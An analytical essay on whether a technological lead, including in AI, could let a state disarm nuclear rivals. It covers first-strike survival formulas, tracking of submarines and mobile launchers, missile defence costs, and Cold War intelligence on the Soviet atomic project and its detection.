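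According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a recent summary of an interview with two security researchers, ethical, political and normative constraints kept the United States from using its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. The size of the stockpile complicates this explanation, because even a president without scruples would have had only 13 unassembled bombs in 1947. But it does not refute the explanation, since a country that had intended from 1945 to use the bomb for conquest would have built far more by then.

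## Retaliation, and whether it can be removed

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The United States could still do far more damage than it would suffer, but it could no longer attack without risking atomic bombs on its own cities or those of its allies. To dominate a rival that has the bomb, a country must destroy the rival's weapons before they can be used, or intercept the ones that are launched.

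A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's forces before the enemy can use them, and a second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for attacks on weapons and command posts rather than cities.

### Why a few surviving weapons may be enough

Brodie argued in 1946 that a good chance of retaliation is enough to frighten even an aggressor who would win. Few governments want anything from a rival so badly that they would give up several of their own cities for it. The attacker must also decide knowing only the odds. A leader who approves a plan with a 90 percent chance of destroying every enemy weapon accepts, for the whole country, a 10 percent chance that some will survive.

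A group of American scholars built a theory on this point. *Rethinking the Bomb*, an essay on American nuclear strategy, calls them the nuclear-revolution school. As the political scientist Stephen Walt summarises their view, a handful of survivable weapons makes others very unlikely to attack a state directly or try to conquer it, so having more weapons than the enemy matters little. Kenneth Waltz, who held an extreme version, thought American estimates of what deterrence required were "absurdly high". Britain and France have acted on something like this view. According to *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), they sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences after absorbing an attack, rather than to match Russia's arsenal.

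Officials have disagreed about how many weapons are enough to deter an attack. In 1968 Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, wanted the United States to be able to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing a surprise attack. That takes hundreds of warheads. In *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, Boyd infers a much lower standard from the way American leaders talk about terrorism. They describe a single terrorist bomb as intolerable, yet they maintain forces designed for a first strike, after which the retaliation could be many times worse. Boyd adds that the usual test of a successful first strike counts only the enemy's assembled weapons, even though an enemy with spare plutonium could build another bomb later.

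The number of surviving missiles needed to deter an attack probably depends on what the attacker expects to happen if he waits. For a government at peace, a first strike that leaves the enemy three missiles means losing two or three cities instead of none. If the government is sure the enemy is about to launch 300 missiles, the same strike may look like the safer choice, because waiting would mean losing nearly all its cities. A few surviving missiles therefore deter an unprovoked attack much better than an attack during a crisis. A state that sets out to dominate the world starts from peace, so it faces the stronger form of deterrence.

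The United States never fully accepted that superiority was meaningless. *Rethinking the Bomb* describes how it agreed to roughly equal numbers in the arms treaties of the 1970s but kept paying for more accurate missiles, submarine hunting and missile defence. This spending made little sense if a few surviving Soviet weapons would deter the United States anyway. It is good evidence that American officials wanted superiority, but weaker evidence that a president would ever have relied on it.

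### How the American advantage shrank after 1949

The Soviet figures in this table are later estimates by independent researchers.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | How the Soviet Union could reach the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | about 5 | Propeller bombers, mostly on one-way flights |
| 1955 | about 2,400 | about 200 | The same, and the first few intercontinental bombers |
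| 1960 | about 18,600 | about 1,600 | Over a hundred intercontinental bombers and a handful of missiles |
| 1965 | about 31,100 | about 6,100 | Bombers, some 200 intercontinental missiles, and submarines with short-range missiles |

The American lead in warheads grew from about 300 to about 25,000, but the advantage it gave shrank. The Soviet Union's safety depended on how many of its weapons would survive an attack and reach America, and in 1950 that number was close to zero. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called the American position between 1949 and 1954 a "wasting asset" in the title of his study. He argued that worry about the shifting balance shaped American policy.

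For a while American striking power grew faster than the Soviet ability to answer. A naval officer who attended a Strategic Air Command briefing in March 1954 noted that the command planned to drop 600 to 750 bombs in one massive attack. But both countries were then moving to hydrogen bombs. After 1955 a single surviving bomber could destroy most of a large city, where in 1950 it could have wrecked only part of one.

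The first Soviet intercontinental missiles were easy targets because they stood on open pads and took hours to fuel. In September 1961, when American intelligence thought there were only 10 to 25 launchers, Carl Kaysen of President Kennedy's staff outlined a small surprise attack on 88 aim points, which covered the bomber bases and missile sites that threatened the United States. Nobody could promise Kennedy that the attack would destroy every weapon. Two years later General Leon Johnson, who ran a secret study of nuclear war, told him that the surviving Soviet forces would inflict unacceptable losses even if the United States struck first. Kennedy asked whether that meant a stalemate, and Johnson said it did. The Soviet Union was then starting to put its missiles in scattered concrete silos, and by the end of the decade it had modern missile submarines as well.

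Scholars disagree about when a disarming first strike ceased to be possible. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale says the United States could have carried one out only for a brief period in the 1950s. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, puts the date in the mid-1960s. Others doubt that Soviet forces were ever as safe as people assumed. *Rethinking the Bomb* cites research that describes Soviet leaders as alarmed by American counterforce weapons and unsure that they could keep a secure second-strike capability indefinitely.

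Part of this disagreement is about what "disarming" means. If it means that no bomb lands on the United States, a disarming strike had probably become impossible by the late 1950s, when bombers from one overlooked airfield could have retaliated. A strike that only had to leave the United States working as a country may have been possible until about 1963. Western Europe was exposed almost throughout, since by 1962 the Soviet Union had hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could hit it. An American president who valued London and Paris as much as New York would therefore have had very little time to launch such a strike.

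### Counting the survivors

A simple formula gives a first estimate of what a first strike would leave:

S = N(1 − p)^n

N is the number of launchers, n is the number of warheads aimed at each one, p is the chance that a single warhead destroys its target, and S is the average number of launchers that survive. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 300 launchers, and each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, the attack uses 600 warheads. On average, the first 300 warheads leave 30 launchers and the second 300 leave 3.

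| Chance that one warhead destroys its target | Survivors of 300 after one warhead each | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 273 | 248 | 226 |
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 38 |
| 90% | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |

Because S is an average, a lucky attacker might destroy every launcher. In the example each launcher has a 1 percent chance of surviving, so the chance that none of the 300 survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Using a third warhead against each launcher, for a total of 900, raises that chance to 74 percent, which still leaves about one chance in four that at least one launcher survives.

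The formula counts launchers, which can mislead when some carry far more than others. By pimpale's figures, a missile submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, so a fully loaded one has 80 to 160 warheads. Three surviving silos might hold three to about thirty. If an enemy has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of sinking each, one survives on average, and that submarine matters more for retaliation than the three silos combined.

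The value of p for a silo depends on accuracy, explosive power and the strength of the silo. A standard approximation is

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where R is the distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo and C is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the warheads fall. If R and C are equal, p is 50 percent. To double R an attacker needs eight times the explosive power, because R grows only with its cube root, but he gets the same result by halving C. This is why designers put so much effort into guidance. A defender can work on R from the other side by pouring more concrete. If he halves R, a warhead that had a 90 percent chance of success drops to 44 percent, and two warheads per silo leave 95 of the 300 instead of 3.

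Planners have sometimes hoped to do more than their arsenals allowed. pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. That would have taken nearly 2,800 warheads, at two per silo. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each, enough to aim one warhead at about a third of the silos.

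### Why the shots are not independent

The formula multiplies the first warhead's chance of failure by the second's. That is correct only if the two fail for unrelated reasons, such as a bad fuse in one. If the silo is stronger than intelligence officers believed, or is mapped in the wrong place, the second warhead fails for the same reason as the first.

This matters a great deal when p is high. Suppose that 5 percent of the silos are too strong for the attacker's warheads, and that the warheads do slightly better against the rest, so the overall success rate is still 90 percent. Two warheads per silo now leave about 16 of the 300 intact, five times as many as the formula predicts. Ten warheads per silo would still leave 15. Single test shots would not reveal the problem, because their success rate would be 90 percent either way.

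Some mistakes could spoil the whole attack. A flaw in the guidance software would affect every missile of one type, and a leak could lead the enemy to move its forces out of their bases the day before. If all the failures were of this kind, an attack with a 90 percent success rate would still leave 30 of the 300 launchers on average, but the actual result would be either no launchers left, with a 90 percent chance, or all 300, with a 10 percent chance.

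The warheads can also interfere with one another. The first explosion at a silo throws up dust and debris that may wreck a second warhead arriving soon after. If the second arrives much later, the silo's missile may already have been launched. No country has fired hundreds of long-range missiles at once, so any estimate of how they would perform together is an extrapolation from single launches.

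### More accurate missiles and better sensors

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. They used mapping software and unclassified models of weapon effects to estimate what an attack could now achieve. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for the Belfer Center, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent today. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 such silos.

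By the survival formula, two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would have left 166 surviving in 1985 and would leave 2 now. To leave only 2 in 1985, the attacker would have needed 49 warheads per silo, or about 9,800 in all. The ratio of R to C in the formula for p has risen about fivefold. Achieving that increase through explosive power alone would have required a warhead about 120 times as powerful.

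More accurate missiles can also destroy silos with smaller explosions. pimpale estimates that a missile accurate to within 50 metres could destroy a hardened silo with 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and that one accurate to within 10 to 15 metres would need only 0.3 kilotons. A 1986 study of half-megaton explosions on American silos estimated between 2.2 and 14.9 million deaths from fallout. pimpale expects tens of thousands of deaths with the smallest warheads. But no intercontinental missile is yet that accurate, and a small warhead that missed by a few dozen metres would leave the silo intact.

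Silos are at known locations, so the harder question is whether an attacker could find the weapons that move. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that scholars have badly underestimated American success in tracking these weapons. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, describes their evidence as a well-documented history of Cold War intelligence, including seabed microphones, microphone arrays towed by ships, and interception of Soviet signals.

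Against submarines, these methods were used in sequence. *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I* explains that satellites and listening stations gave the first sign that a Soviet submarine was preparing to sail. Microphones off Norway and between Greenland, Iceland and Britain then picked it up on its way out, and an American attack submarine tried to follow it. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine that covered 8,870 nautical miles and spent 19 days on alert. The Soviet captain's fixed routine made his submarine easier to follow. He rose to periscope depth twice a day, turned at set times to listen for pursuers, and often used his active sonar, which anyone nearby could hear.

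Lieber and Press even claim, in the Belfer Center summary, that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg 2005) shows that American naval strategy in the 1980s explicitly targeted these submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war.

Ross admires Long and Green's research but expects opponents to seize on how often it uses words such as "likely" and "could" about what American intelligence was able to do. The hedging is reasonable, because much of the record is still secret, but it means that evidence of tracking Soviet submarines doesn't establish that the Navy could have disarmed them. To remove the threat, the Navy would have had to sink all of those at sea within minutes of one another, on an order that had to reach its own submerged captains,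 and losing contact with even one would have left the Soviets with dozens of warheads.

The evidence is weaker still for mobile missiles on land. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied pilots flew some 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles without one confirmed kill of a mobile launcher, even though they controlled the air. A decade later, *Counterforce Revisited* reports, an official review of American nuclear policy still listed mobile targets among those the United States needed to get better at destroying. Lieber and Press accept that finding concealed forces remains a major challenge. They also accept that strong states can still protect their arsenals, but they argue that doing so is getting harder, especially for weaker states with few weapons.

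Even that claim depends on how much each side gains. Cheaper computers and drones improve the search, but they also make better decoys and jammers, and the hider can attack a network of sensors. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that artificial intelligence may help deception at least as much as detection. An automated system that sorts millions of images for missile launchers will pick out objects that resemble launchers, and an enemy who learns which features it uses can produce many decoys with those features.

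### Warning time and the order to fire

The calculation so far assumes that the victim's missiles stay in their silos, but the victim may launch them on warning of an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and satellites can detect its launch almost at once. If the victim launches its missiles before the attacker's arrive, the attack hits empty silos.

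pimpale breaks the victim's task into steps. Sensors must detect the attack and send the data to leaders, who have to judge who is attacking and what to do. They must then transmit orders and codes, and the crews must launch the missiles early enough for them to get clear. An attacker who delays any one of these steps may delay the whole response past the moment of impact. A missile that a submarine fires on a low trajectory from near the coast can hit a target 3,000 kilometres inland within ten minutes. Leaders would probably need at least fifteen to decide.

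In 2006 Lieber and Press modelled a US nuclear first strike meant to prevent Russian retaliation, which pimpale summarises. The plan assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 aim points. Submarines and bombers would strike first, and land-based missiles would complete the attack minutes later. To have enough submarines in position, the Navy would keep some at sea past their scheduled return while their replacements sailed on time. The warhead count is a serious obstacle, since the New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The attack would also need months of secret preparation by several services, and one careless message could put Russian forces on alert.

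American practice has left some room for such an attack. A 1981 presidential directive ruled out relying on launching missiles on warning alone, and a White House official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm explosions before launching. False alarms are a good reason for this caution, such as the one in 1983 when sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of an American launch. But Russia and China have recently moved toward launching on warning, and pimpale thinks fear of an American first strike was one of China's reasons.

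The attacker might also try to kill the leaders or cut their communications. pimpale guesses that transferring authority to a surviving commander would delay the victim's response by about ten minutes. That delay could save the attacker from missiles in silos, but it would help much less against submarines, whose crews can retaliate hours or days later. A British submarine captain carries a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells him what to do if his country has been destroyed. Killing the government would also leave nobody to surrender to the attacker.

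### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers with AI

*The Standstill Conundrum* argues that sensors have become so common, and the analysis of large amounts of data so good, that an enemy will be able to reliably find even moving submarines and launchers. This assumes that the searcher can combine many weak signals faster than the hider can disguise them. pimpale asks more narrowly what a country could do if its AI were well ahead of everyone else's. In the scenario, set between 2032 and 2038, either the United States or China has the lead, and AI does most programming and routine office work and much of the design of new weapons.

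The ocean is too big to bomb blindly. By pimpale's figures, a one-megaton depth charge can destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles, an area of about 16 square miles. Covering a million square miles of ocean would take more than 60,000 of them. But if sensors narrowed a submarine's position to a circle ten miles in radius, a few dozen would be enough. The attacker therefore needs only a rough position for each submarine, but must have all the positions at once.

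No known sensor can do this alone. Submarines are now so quiet that the noise of the sea hides them from passive microphones. Active sonar reaches perhaps 50 to 100 kilometres, but it reveals the searcher. A magnetic detector that Chinese scientists developed in 2017 could find a submarine 6 kilometres away. Because magnetic fields weaken with the cube of distance, a detector that worked at 60 kilometres would have to be a thousand times as sensitive. Lasers on satellites can reach about 200 metres down, but they don't work through cloud or ice. Radar satellites can look for a submarine's wake, but the wake is faint if the submarine is deep and moving slowly.

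pimpale's hope rests on combining all of these, since AI is good at extracting weak signals and at software generally. With a large enough lead, pimpale estimates, a country could build the necessary network in two to four years, while even an AI-assisted defender would need five to seven to produce a new class of submarine. The comparison somewhat favours the attacker. A defender can change patrol routes, send out decoys or keep more boats at sea long before it has a new submarine.

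pimpale reports a less alarming 2025 study by Stefanick, who examined the likely methods of finding, attacking and protecting missile submarines over the next twenty years and expects the hiding side to benefit more. pimpale accepts that this may be right when both sides have similar technology, so the two estimates differ mainly over whether one country can get many years ahead. pimpale also admits that AI may do little for mass production, which depends on factory skills that nobody has written down. If so, better AI would speed up the design of the satellites much more than their production.

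Mobile launchers are easier to see. Commercial radar satellites can already image a moving truck, and one now passes over a given region about every 30 minutes. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can go 20 kilometres in any direction the roads allow. pimpale expects both the United States and China to have near-continuous coverage by about 2030, even without an AI advantage. A launcher could still move while the warhead was in flight. In ten minutes at the same speed, it would cover almost 7 kilometres, which may put it out of reach of a single warhead unless the attacker can correct the warhead's aim in flight.

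Defenders have cheap ways to hide mobile launchers from radar satellites. pimpale, drawing on a 2025 study by MacDonald, lists driving only when no satellite is overhead, using steep valleys, jamming the radar, and covering roads with metal mesh that blocks it. Defenders can also build decoys. If a country with 100 launchers builds 400 convincing copies, an attacker who wants two warheads on each needs 1,000 instead of 200. pimpale thinks defenders could put these measures in place within months. An attacker could respond with satellites that detect exhaust gas. The defender could then seal the tunnels or run the trucks on electric power, but this would turn the mobile force into an expensive fixed one.

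A complete surprise attack would require none of this. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where ordinary missiles can hit them, and only a few submarines at sea. pimpale considers this the most feasible version of a first strike. It is also the version a government has least reason to order, since quarrels serious enough to make leaders think of nuclear war usually put the other side's forces on alert first.

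### Missile defence

An attacker who expects a first strike to miss a few weapons can try to shoot those down after they are launched. There are three chances to intercept a long-range missile. For the first few minutes, while its engines burn, the missile is bright and has not yet released its warheads, but it is usually over enemy territory. The warheads then coast through space for about 20 minutes, but light decoys travel just like them. In the last half-minute, the air slows the decoys more than the warheads, so the defense can tell them apart, but a battery on the ground can protect only a small area.

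The existing American system attacks warheads in space with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. By pimpale's figures, each has a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at every warhead raises the chance of stopping it to 96 percent, but the interceptors then run out after 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is only about 63 percent. If one submarine launched 80 warheads and the operators fired one interceptor at each of the first 44, about 56 warheads would get through. These figures again treat the shots as independent, but a decoy good enough to divert one interceptor would probably divert the next three.

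President Trump ordered a much larger system, later named Golden Dome, in January 2025, and that May he put its cost at $175 billion. It revives a 1980s plan for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning. pimpale wrote in 2026 that the system was still in development and that there was no public figure for the number of interceptors.

Satellites keep moving, so almost all interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the world when an enemy launches. A country needs a whole constellation to have one interceptor in range, and a second constellation to stop a second missile from the same place. The American Physical Society's 2025 study of missile defence estimated that an attempt to stop ten solid-fuel missiles launched together from North Korea would take about 16,000 interceptors. pimpale assumes 10,000 for a single missile and 100,000 for ten.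 The estimates for ten missiles differ by a factor of six, but in both the number of interceptors rises in proportion to the number of missiles, and a submarine can fire about one missile a minute.

pimpale puts the cost of 100,000 interceptors at only $20 billion. Half of that is for launches at $100 per kilogram, a price that depends on fully reusable rockets, and half for interceptors at $100,000 each, which depends on AI doing most of the engineering. At the current price of about $1,600 per kilogram the launches alone would cost $160 billion. If each interceptor cost as much as the 1980s design, between $0.9 million and $1.5 million in today's money, the total would be $250 billion to $300 billion. Satellites in low orbit also last only about five years. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so even the higher figure is possible for a government that wants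 the system badly enough, but the tenfold saving is an assumption about future factories.

pimpale does not expect any such system to stop an intact arsenal. It would have to deal only with what a first strike had missed, perhaps a few dozen warheads, and the better the strike, the less the defence would have to do. An attacker might also have weapons in orbit that could destroy a submarine minutes after its first launch, so that it got off one or two missiles instead of sixteen. The requirement is still severe. To let through no more than one warhead in 320, which is what 20 missiles with 16 warheads each would carry, the defence must work 99.7 percent of the time on its first real use.

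A country also cannot build a hundred thousand interceptors in secret. pimpale assumes construction would take three to five years, and the rival would see the launches and understand their purpose. In the 1960s, American officials gave up a nationwide defence against the Soviet Union partly because they expected it to respond with more missiles. A rival today could add warheads and decoys, keep more submarines at sea, or have several submarines fire from the same place to exhaust the interceptors above them. It could also attack while the constellation was half finished, because it would know its weapons were about to lose their value.

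## Rivals who hide: finding forces and secret projects

A disarming strike works only against weapons the attacker can find. Submarines and mobile launchers are part of that problem, but a rival can hide three kinds of things: the targets it values, a project to copy the owner's technology, and a weapon its agents have already smuggled into the owner's territory. Bomber bases and oil refineries rarely move, so an old map may be enough to find them. A secret project can spend years under a false name before it makes anything dangerous. A smuggled weapon may be no bigger than a crate, and the owner must search for it among its own citizens' ordinary goods.

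Factories, like submarines, are hard to bomb without knowing where they are. An atomic bomb of 1950 could wreck buildings across roughly 2.8 square miles. If an attacker knows a factory's location to within a mile, one bomb will probably destroy it. If he knows it only to within five miles, he needs about 28 bombs to cover the whole circle. At 20 miles he needs about 450, more than the United States had in 1950. The number rises with the square of the uncertainty, and an attacker who knew only that the factory was somewhere in the Soviet Union would need about three million.

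### What American intelligence knew of the Soviet project

Much of the early evidence came from Germans. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the search at the CIA, describes it in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the German atomic project, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. Other scientists followed, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz. American and British officers began intercepting their letters home, and in October 1946 Riehl wrote to his former secretary from Elektrostal, a town about 40 miles east of Moscow. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom the Soviets had flown to Moscow for a job interview, then fled to the West. He reported that Riehl's group was producing uranium metal in quantity and that Hertz was working on isotope separation at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea.

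The best clue to the Soviet bomb project was a shipment of calcium. Chemists can use very pure calcium to separate uranium metal from its ore. In December 1946 an engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant had started making it. Within weeks the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) points out that the United States then made only three to five tons a year. In 1947 the CIA obtained the papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal. Lowenhaupt writes that analysts then had to conclude that the Soviets were at least trying to build a large plutonium reactor, but they could not tell from this evidence where.

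The reactor was near Kyshtym, in the Urals. Bukharin shows in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* how early the need for concealment affected its design. In November 1945 the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, objected to the site planners first proposed because it would need cooling towers, and their steam would give the plant away, especially in winter. He wanted to cool the reactor with water from a lake instead. When told that pilots could navigate by the lake, he replied that the district was full of lakes of similar shape. By late 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were working there, and the new town was not on any map. The security police chose men with years left to serve and afterwards sent them to remote camps to finish their sentences.

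Two years after the Soviet test, British analysts located one group of German scientists near this site. The censor had left little in the group's letters except descriptions of the weather, so the analysts compared each one with Soviet weather charts for the same day. After about a dozen comparisons, only one stretch of the Urals fitted them all. One man had also described his train journey, and the timetables pointed to Kyshtym. Lowenhaupt says this placed the group within 20 miles of the town. An attacker with only this information would still have needed the 450 bombs.

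### The estimates of when a Soviet bomb would appear

Even good evidence that a project exists may not show when it will finish. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for the US government's best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Steury and Burr's (2009) edited collection of declassified records traces how that estimate changed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

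| Date of the estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Analysts issued the last of these estimates three weeks after the test. Their director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, had already told President Truman on 9 September about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, in a memo that Foreign Policy later featured. Burr attributes the blunder to the office's lack of contact with scientific intelligence. The analysts corrected the error on 25 October in the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), which credits the explosion to the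 top priority the Soviet government had given the project.

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the estimate had been only a few months out, but its earliest date was about ten months late and its most probable date was almost four years late.

The main cause was Western geologists' mistaken belief, based on prewar surveys, that the Soviet Union had very little uranium ore. In June 1947 CIA analysts recognised that the calcium shipments implied two large reactors, but they decided that the Soviets could not fuel them. They estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium still in the ground, which would have lasted less than four years at 60 tons of metal a month. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about. But even the amount the CIA estimated was enough for a bomb, because the first Soviet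 plutonium reactor took only about 150 tons of uranium. A shortage of ore limits the number of bombs a country can build far more than it delays the first one.

Steury also blames the analysts for judging Soviet progress by American experience, but that method worked better than his criticism suggests. In June 1947 the analysts worked out a worst case, in which the Soviets had just started a small experimental reactor and would now go as fast as the Americans had. The United States had taken 31 months to get from its first reactor to its first test, so the worst case put the first Soviet bomb in January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had actually started up in December 1946, and the test came 32 months later. The American pace was almost exactly right, and nearly all of the error in the worst case came from assuming that the reactor had started five months later than it did.

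Better intelligence might also have misled them. A plutonium reactor needs a material to slow down its neutrons, usually heavy water or very pure graphite. In a covering note to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department reported definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. He reasoned that if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. He had not heard even poor rumours of reactor-grade graphite, though he did not rule it out. He also mentioned signs of a finished chemical plant of the kind that extracts plutonium, but warned that his colleagues might be misreading them. The Soviets did have a heavy-water programme, but the reactor near Kyshtym used graphite, which Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 would be quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

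These errors affect whether the bomb could have been dominant, because an owner who expects to keep a monopoly until 1953 has little reason to use it in 1949. The American stockpile more than tripled during 1949, so anyone who trusted the estimate and was considering war would have preferred to wait.

### How air sampling found the test

The Americans did much better at detecting the explosion. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, assigned the air force to watch for foreign atomic tests. An atomic explosion in the open air produces radioactive particles that the wind can carry for thousands of miles, and an aircraft can catch them on a filter. The detection network was not running routinely until the spring of 1949. If the Soviets had tested their bomb a year earlier, the Americans might well have missed it.

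On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft carrying these filters flew from Japan to Alaska, where technicians found radioactivity on the filters. It was the system's 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111, so nobody took it as proof. More aircraft went up to collect air samples. The Americans warned the British that the same air would soon pass north of Scotland, and British crews, whose next routine flight was not due until 14 September, flew special missions to sample it. The US Navy also found fallout in rainwater, which it had been collecting secretly in Alaska and Washington since April.

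Chemists at Los Alamos and at a private company, Tracerlab, analysed the particles separately. Fission products decay at different rates, so the proportions that remain show how long ago the explosion took place. The Los Alamos group estimated that the debris was no more than a month old. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August. The debris also showed that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a layer of uranium. Burr regards Ziegler and Jacobson's *Spying Without Spies* (1995) as the authoritative history of this work. He thinks Truman's announcement probably stunned Stalin. The Soviet government had not known that the Americans could detect a test, and had hoped to keep its bomb secret to avoid speeding up the American programme.

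The aircraft had found a bomb that was already finished. The reactor that made its plutonium had been running since June 1948, and the network had raised no alarm about it. To keep a monopoly, its owner must find a rival's project while there is still time to stop it, and a test comes too late for that. A rival may also skip the test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first exploding one of that design, and South Africa later built six bombs without a test explosion.

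The warning had some military value. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, so for a couple of years the United States would have faced few bombs in return if it had attacked. But it would have had to find those bombs as well as the plants, and bombs are much easier to move.

### A bomb already inside the country

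At a Senate hearing on 5 December 1945, Senator Eugene Millikin asked Oppenheimer whether the United States had instruments that could detect an atomic bomb coming across the border. Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb* quotes his answer that the radiation was not very penetrating, and that in many designs a mass of other material would surround the radioactive part, so little might be detectable from outside. He said that if someone hired him to search the cellars of Washington, his most important tool would be a screwdriver, to open the crates. Oppenheimer may have made this remark twice, since Bird (2014) places a shorter version in a closed hearing in the spring of 1946, where Oppenheimer also agreed that three or four men could destroy New York with a smuggled bomb.

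A few years later Oppenheimer persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem. The study, known as the Screwdriver Report, was still secret when Bird wrote about it. By his account, American leaders understood by then that there was no defence against such an attack.

American intelligence took the possibility seriously in the following years. *Like the commies before them*, in Maclean's, describes a 1951 estimate that considered whether Soviet agents might bring in the parts of a bomb by submarine or across the Mexican border and assemble them with the help of American sympathisers. If inspectors open one crate in twenty at random, they have a 5 percent chance of opening the crate that holds a complete bomb. Splitting the bomb among five crates raises their chance of opening at least one to 23 percent, but they may mistake the part inside for ordinary machinery.

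The bombs of the time were poorly suited to being hidden for long. A five-ton Fat Man left in a cellar would have needed a crew of trained technicians to keep it working. Agents could more easily have exploded one on a ship soon after the ship reached port. Later designs were far smaller and needed less maintenance.

A hidden bomb is also an awkward deterrent. It can't deter the owner of a dominant technology if he doesn't know about it, but if the rival tells him, he will start searching for it and may think the claim is a bluff. The rival must also trust a few agents in a foreign city with a weapon that could start a war. In the early 1950s, American officials thought that smuggling bombs would expose the Soviet Union to a considerably greater risk of premature discovery, which might have lost it the advantage of surprise. There is no public evidence that any state has ever planted such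 a bomb, but the owner of a dominant technology would need much better detection instruments to be confident that no rival had.

Detectors have improved since then. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* argues that steady improvement deters terrorists more than the detectors' capabilities alone would, because terrorists can't be sure what they will face. This uncertainty probably deters a government less, because it can buy or build similar detectors and test its packaging against them.

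### The odds of catching every secret project

The owner of a dominant technology has to stop every rival project, since his rivals need only one to succeed. Suppose a secret project takes four years, and the owner has a 30 percent chance of discovering it each year. The probability that it escapes discovery for all four years is 0.7^4, or about 24 percent.

That may sound good enough. But if five countries each run such a project, and their chances are independent, the owner catches all five with a probability of 0.76^5, or about 25 percent. Three times out of four, at least one rival gets the technology. In general, if d is the yearly chance of discovery, T the number of years and k the number of projects,

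chance of catching all = [1 − (1 − d)^T]^k

| Yearly chance of discovery | Chance that one four-year project escapes | Chance of catching all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 24% | 25% |
| 50% | 6% | 72% |
| 70% | 0.8% | 96% |

The 30 percent figure is only an illustration. The table shows that better sensing makes a large difference in the middle of the range, where raising the yearly chance from 30 to 50 percent nearly triples the chance of catching everyone. To be 95 percent sure of catching everyone, the owner needs a yearly chance of about 68 percent. Aircraft and satellites have improved sensing in this way. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls choosing targets for the U-2 spy plane's first flights over Soviet atomic sites, in August 1957. His main target was a secret city near Tomsk, in Siberia.

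Discovering a secret project has to mean learning enough about it, early enough, to stop it. By that standard the United States never discovered the Soviet project, although it knew by 1947 that the Soviets were trying to make plutonium. If the owner needs a year to confirm a finding and act on it, he must discover each project within its first three years, and his chance of stopping all five falls from 25 to 12 percent.

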